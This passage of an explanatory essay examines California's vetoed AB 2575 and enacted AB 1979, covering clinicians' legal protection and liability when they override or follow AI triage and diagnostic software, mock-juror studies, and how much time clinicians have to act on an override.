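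A coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans opposed the bill. In California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), it argued that the bill would let workers override software without review or supervision and dismiss information that could save a patient's life. It also argued that a hospital could face liability for disciplining a clinician over a harmful override, or even for examining the case through peer review. The coalition objected to disclosure duties too, but its letter predates the final version of the bill, and the summary of that version doesn't include such duties.

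The opponents were right that some overrides deserve correction. In the three American emergency departments, nurses who rarely agreed with the triage software always performed worse than it did, and a hospital must be able to investigate that pattern. But the coalition overstated the freedom the bill would give workers, since the final text tied professional judgment to the worker's scope of practice and the patient's needs. If a hospital could punish any override, it would also discourage correct ones, probably most easily among junior clinicians.

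Holland & Knight report that the governor vetoed the bill because he considered its "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both problems are real. Employers often have several reasons for disciplining someone, so it would be hard to establish that an override was the only one. Someone would also have to decide whether the punished nurse had used good judgment.

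Neither reason applies to the limit on the legal defence, which courts would have handled. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, notes that the veto message does not discuss this provision, so the governor's view of it is unknown. Holland & Knight reports that the governor praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

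### What California did enact

On the same day, the governor signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Health facilities, clinics and physicians must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed clinician exercises independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. The law covers software that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment and the "timing of care", so it appears to include triage. According to Holland & Knight, violations count as unprofessional conduct, which the state's medical board and other licensing boards can punish.

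AB 1979 also prohibits health providers from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. If changing a patient's acuity level is one of those functions, a hospital could not let software raise the level automatically, even though this is the use of automatic triage with the strongest case for it. A provisional flag that calls a nurse would be legally safer, but the patient would have to wait for the nurse.

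Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said there was still work to do on AI in healthcare and on human oversight. California now requires hospitals to preserve clinicians' judgment, but AB 2575's specific protections for clinicians who override the software did not become law. Other employment and whistleblower laws may still protect some of these clinicians.

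### Liability for following or overriding advice

A clinician can be sued if a patient comes to harm, whether the clinician followed the software or overrode it. In an American malpractice case, the patient usually has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done, and that this caused the injury. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) considered cases where the software's advice was right or wrong, where it recommended standard or unusual treatment, and where the physician accepted or rejected it. They concluded that physicians mainly risk liability when they depart from standard care and the patient is injured, whatever the software recommended.

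That gives doctors a reason to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. If the software correctly recommends an unusual treatment, a doctor takes a legal risk by following it and little by ignoring it. The triage nurse would be judged on whether a competent nurse would have asked the dizzy woman to stand. The level 3 recommendation might help explain the mistake but would not automatically excuse it.

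Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people also take the advice itself into account. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a physician's treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI software recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting a recommendation of standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of nonstandard care and giving standard care did not protect the physician in the same way.

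Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how people judge a doctor who overrides a correct warning. Participants read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when the software had detected the bleed, compared with 56% when the radiologist had not used AI and 50% when the software had also missed it. When participants also learned how often the software's warnings were false, the 73% share fell to 49%. In a second version, about a missed lung cancer, this information made much less difference.

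These results are relevant to alert fatigue. More than four in five of the Copenhagen warnings were false, and a dispatcher who dismissed a true one would have a better defence if the jury knew that. A hospital's records of false warnings could therefore help its staff in court as well as help improve the software.

Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Neither experiment varied how much time the doctor had, so it isn't clear whether jurors would forgive a doctor who had seconds to decide. They might excuse the doctor because nobody could have checked the warning in that time, or they might think that a doctor with no time to check it should have followed it.

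Lawsuits also give a distorted picture of overrides, because a doctor who correctly dismisses a false warning leaves no injured patient to sue. At triage, this would encourage nurses to enter the more urgent of two levels. If a patient has a stroke after the nurse entered level 3 against the software's recommendation of level 2, the record contains evidence against the nurse. Raising a healthy patient to level 2 makes the other patients each wait a little longer, but they will probably never know why. Fear of liability could therefore reduce under-triage but increase over-triage.

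### Blaming the clinician who did not override

AB 2575 would have removed a defence based on superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the original fault and the injury. If the dizzy woman sued the manufacturer over the level 3 recommendation, the manufacturer could argue that the nurse was free to enter level 2 and that the failure to do so was the true cause of the woman's injury. CalMatters notes that California already bars defendants from blaming harm on AI acting autonomously. AB 2575 would also have barred them from blaming the human who did not stop the AI.

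The veto keeps this defence available, but the defence may not succeed. American courts generally do not let a later mistake break the causal link if it was foreseeable, and a busy nurse's acceptance of a plausible recommendation is foreseeable. The FDA's reasoning that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review time-critical advice could also help the patient. A manufacturer would struggle to reconcile it with a claim that this nurse should have caught the error. The guidance wouldn't bind a court, however, and removing the defence would still have spared patients from having to argue against it.

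The provision would have mattered less for hospitals that employ their nurses, because an employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence anyway. It would have mattered more in a claim against the manufacturer, or where the hospital didn't employ the doctor.

The EU has adopted a broader rule in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and helped cause the injury, which could be difficult for the dizzy woman because stroke was not among the outcomes the model predicted.

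Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, advise hospitals to consider how likely an error is, how likely people are to catch it before it causes harm, and how serious the harm would be. On that advice, a hospital buying software for decisions that leave little time to catch an error should demand better terms from the manufacturer, such as a promise to cover the hospital's legal costs.

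### A right to override without time to use it

A legal right to override applies at the last step of the sequence, when a clinician has noticed a conflict and has to act on it. Suppose that fear of punishment stops one in five clinicians who notice a wrong recommendation from overriding it, and that a legal right removes this fear completely. Under the earlier model's assumptions about how fast staff notice errors, clinicians would then correct about 20 more errors in every 100 if the consequence window is an hour, about 13 more if it is 15 minutes, and no more if it is five minutes.

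The trauma experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants had chosen most of their wrong answers before the wrong advice appeared, so protection from retaliation would not have changed those answers. But an online experiment can't show how much more clinicians would worry about disagreeing with the software if their employer could retaliate.

A right can still help in an emergency if staff use it before the patient arrives. Nurses who can object without risk may persuade a hospital to switch off a model that gives dizzy patients too low a priority, or to stop requiring a typed reason for every disagreement. Regulators could interpret California's "reasonable steps" to include a one-key override and enough staff to reassess patients in the waiting room. Liability rules don't depend on the clinician having time either, because they influence what manufacturers build and hospitals buy.

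The right would have made no difference to the dizzy woman at ten o'clock, because the nurse already had the authority to enter level 2 and saw no reason to do so. It would have protected the nurse who raised the woman's level at half past eleven.
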